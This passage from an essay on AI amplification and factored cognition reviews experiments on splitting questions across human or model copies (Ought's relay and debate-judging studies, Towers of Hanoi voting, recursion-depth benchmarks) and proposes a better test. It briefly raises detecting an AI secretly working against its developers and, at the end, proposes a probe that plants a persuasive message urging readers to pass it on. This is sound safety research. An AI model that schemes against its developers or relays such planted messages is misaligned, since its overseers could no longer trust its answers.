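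One participant sometimes received ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and spent the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when an earlier player had identified a separate task. For example, an earlier player had noted that one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the participant could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

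That task is the sort of subquestion Hugh might delegate, but most of the relay worked differently. Players saw the original problem and everyone's notes, so they continued one attempt rather than answering isolated questions. Goldhaber later commented that the experiment provided little evidence about factored cognition, because the poor results might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

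Ought's next approach was closer to HCH. It asked people to judge arguments rather than produce answers, and each judge saw only one step. Ought (2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim. A judge might then see only the main claim and its subclaims, or only one subclaim and its quotations.

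At least four judges rated each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, so the steps were AND branches. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations, and at depth 2, the argument had subclaims with their own quotations.

Accuracy was 55% at depth 0, 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. But Ought chose the thresholds separately for each depth after seeing the results, and three other settings at depth 2 gave 67%, 59% and 55%. The gain from the extra level of subclaims at depth 2 is also too small to mean much, with 34 of 49 correct compared with 33 of 51 at depth 1. The larger jump from depth 0 to depth 1 mainly shows that people judge a claim better when they can see some evidence.

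The best depth-2 setting accepted only one false claim, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought preferred rejecting true claims to accepting false ones. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, so a few different judgments could change the verdict on a whole argument.

Some mistakes came directly from isolation. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations, in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", sounded convincing on their own. The full review made it clear that the characters were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation, so a judge who saw only the quotations had little chance of noticing the mistake. The same could happen to Hugh if a copy told him that "the defences held" and the fact that the flood was small was in a document he never saw.

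### Whether Ought's failures count against the idea

These results are disappointing for amplification, but even complete failure wouldn't have refuted it. A relay of 41 people is much smaller than an HCH tree, and the players were strangers with no time to develop shared habits. Copies of one model could all learn the same method of splitting questions, and software could store useful methods for reuse. Ought also chose difficult tests on which success would have been impressive, so failing them would count less against amplification than failing easy ones.

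Suppose a ten-minute relay had a 10% chance of working well if amplification works and a 2% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, success would have raised someone's confidence in amplification from 50% to 83%, while failure lowers it only to 48%. The experiment was worth running, but a failure is only weak evidence against amplification.

This defence could excuse any failure, so supporters need to specify a test that amplification should pass with a tree of a realistic size. Sceptics can also point to ordinary companies, which benefit from dividing intellectual work well but still rely on colleagues explaining things to each other all day. Copies of one person might avoid the office politics that companies have, but well-meaning people also split problems badly. For example, the cheapest way to protect a riverside car park may be to move it, but a copy asked only for the price of a flood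 barrier has no reason to suggest that.

### Models that answer isolated parts

Models make larger experiments possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the current position, the previous move and a strategy to follow, and returned only the next move and the resulting position.

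The system requested repeated answers for each move until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from confused reasoning. If a single reply is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, close to what Meyerson and colleagues saw for short replies, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves correctly. Using a single reply per move would almost certainly fail. At an error rate of one in a hundred, a lead of three would succeed only 34% of the time, but a lead of four would succeed 99% of the time.

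The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in long reasoning. This is strong evidence that errors don't have to build up over a long series of separate calls, but it depends on mistakes being mostly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, although one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

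Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the way to split the task and the strategy, and they leave finding a good split to other work. The voting on moves didn't use an answer key, but they used known correct moves to estimate the error rate and to choose a model and a voting margin. Their method also requires the right answer to be at least as likely as any wrong one.

In another test of isolated calls, Yang and colleagues trained a very small model to decide whether a player could force a win in Go on a four-by-four board. Each call handled one position, passed possible next positions to new calls, and got back only "win" or "lose". The model reproduced the whole search correctly on 91.8% of new positions, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one chain of thought. On searches longer than any in training, the scores were 38.5% and 1.0%.

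The two methods named the winner almost equally well on ordinary positions, at 99.2% and 96.9%, so the advantage lay mainly in the reasoning behind the answer. But an exact solver had produced every training example, including how to split each position. The experiment shows that a model can learn to delegate from such examples, but amplification has no solver to produce them for hard questions.

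### When the model has to choose the split

Models are less reliable when they write their own subquestions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested a method in which a model writes subquestions and answers each in a separate context. The model generally split questions sensibly, and its written reasoning was a more accurate account of how it reached its answers than an ordinary chain of thought. But it sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question. When it received no useful answer, it might repeat the subquestion instead of adding the missing context.

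Stronger models are now better at splitting questions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) checked 120 splits written by a 72-billion-parameter model and found most usable. Its main experiments still used splits that people had verified, partly because weaker models were less dependable.

Even a good split helps only on some tasks. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes three sources of error when a model reads a long text in pieces: the pieces may depend on one another, the model may make more mistakes as its input gets longer, and the final step may combine the results badly. Splitting reduces the errors caused by length but can increase the other two. If the pieces are fairly independent, a weaker model that reads them separately can beat a stronger one that reads the whole text at once.

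This may help to explain the mixed results in Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, which varies how many levels of recursive calls a model can make. On OOLONG, a test that requires combining information from almost every entry in a long list, the scores were:

| Model | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

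Kimi K2 could already handle the long list, so recursion could do little to reduce confusion and had many chances to introduce mistakes. DeepSeek's improvement is less impressive than it looks because, in a run where it scored zero without recursion, Wang reports that the model had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. Each condition had only 20 questions and a single run, and the conditions used different amounts of computation. On a simple retrieval task, going from no recursion to depth 2 raised DeepSeek's average time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 70%.

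GPT-5, by contrast, improved with each extra level in Zhang and colleagues' test on pairs of list entries. They also found that a model's first attempt at a split strongly affected its final score, even though the model often recovered from a bad start.

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested nine models, from a tiny local one to a frontier model, using a design that moves everything that follows fixed rules into software and leaves the model only the rest. All nine scored identically on the subtasks the researchers had separated out, but scores still varied with the model's strength on the one task that didn't decompose. Amplification is meant for questions where much of the difficulty may lie in parts that don't decompose, such as how much extra cost a safer flood barrier would justify.

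*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for alignment research. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers. One subquestion might be how relevant an experiment on another model is. Experts could disagree about that, and an overall assessment that relied on the wrong judgment could be invalid. Splitting the question is still useful if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but the paper treats how often this is true of alignment research as an open question.

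### An experiment that would discriminate

A better test would combine features that existing experiments have mostly studied separately. The questions could concern long planning files or collections of contracts, written after the model's training ended so that it couldn't have memorised them. Experts would read all the material, agree on the answers and keep them from the researchers until every method had finished, so that nobody could use them to train an evaluator, write prompts, set a voting threshold or decide when to stop.

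The model would have to write its own subquestions, and each copy would see only the text that another copy sent it. The researchers would compare several depths with the same total computation, so any advantage of deeper trees would have to come from better organisation. The total would include everything the model reads as well as what it writes. With a budget of 1.2 million tokens and five subquestions at each split, a tree of depth 1 has six copies with 200,000 tokens each. At depth 2 there are 31 copies with about 39,000 each, and at depth 3 there are 156 with fewer than 8,000 each.

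The test would also give the same budget to each of the alternatives, which are one long chain of reasoning, a vote among independent attempts, and a tree search in which the same model scores the steps. If all the methods improved together as the budget grew, extra computation would be the likely explanation. The evidence for amplification would be strong only if delegation beat the alternatives and kept its lead at greater depths.

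Some more comparisons would help explain a failure. If delegation did well only when every copy could also see the original question, the subquestions weren't self-contained. If it did well with subquestions written by people but not with the model's own, the model was bad at splitting questions. The researchers could also replace one reply near the bottom of the decomposition with a plausible mistake and record how often this changed the final answer at each depth.

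The experiment would need many more than 20 questions. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires roughly 350 questions per method if each method gets different questions. Asking every method the same questions could reduce that number.

To test the training cycle, the researchers would train the model on the delegated answers, let the new model answer the next set of subquestions, and repeat several times. They would save a copy of the model after each cycle and score all the copies at the end. Steady improvement would show that the cycle can continue without an answer key, while a decline like the one in *ReSAIL* would show that it can't, at least in that form.

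The person's aims are harder to test, because no expert can write an answer key for how much a town should pay to reduce its flood risk. Researchers could have a particular person study a few such decisions for weeks and record their conclusions, then check whether the model's recommendations move closer to that person's judgment or further away with each cycle. They could also take a reply near the bottom of the tree, add a persuasive but irrelevant message that urges each reader to pass it on, and see whether the message reaches the top.
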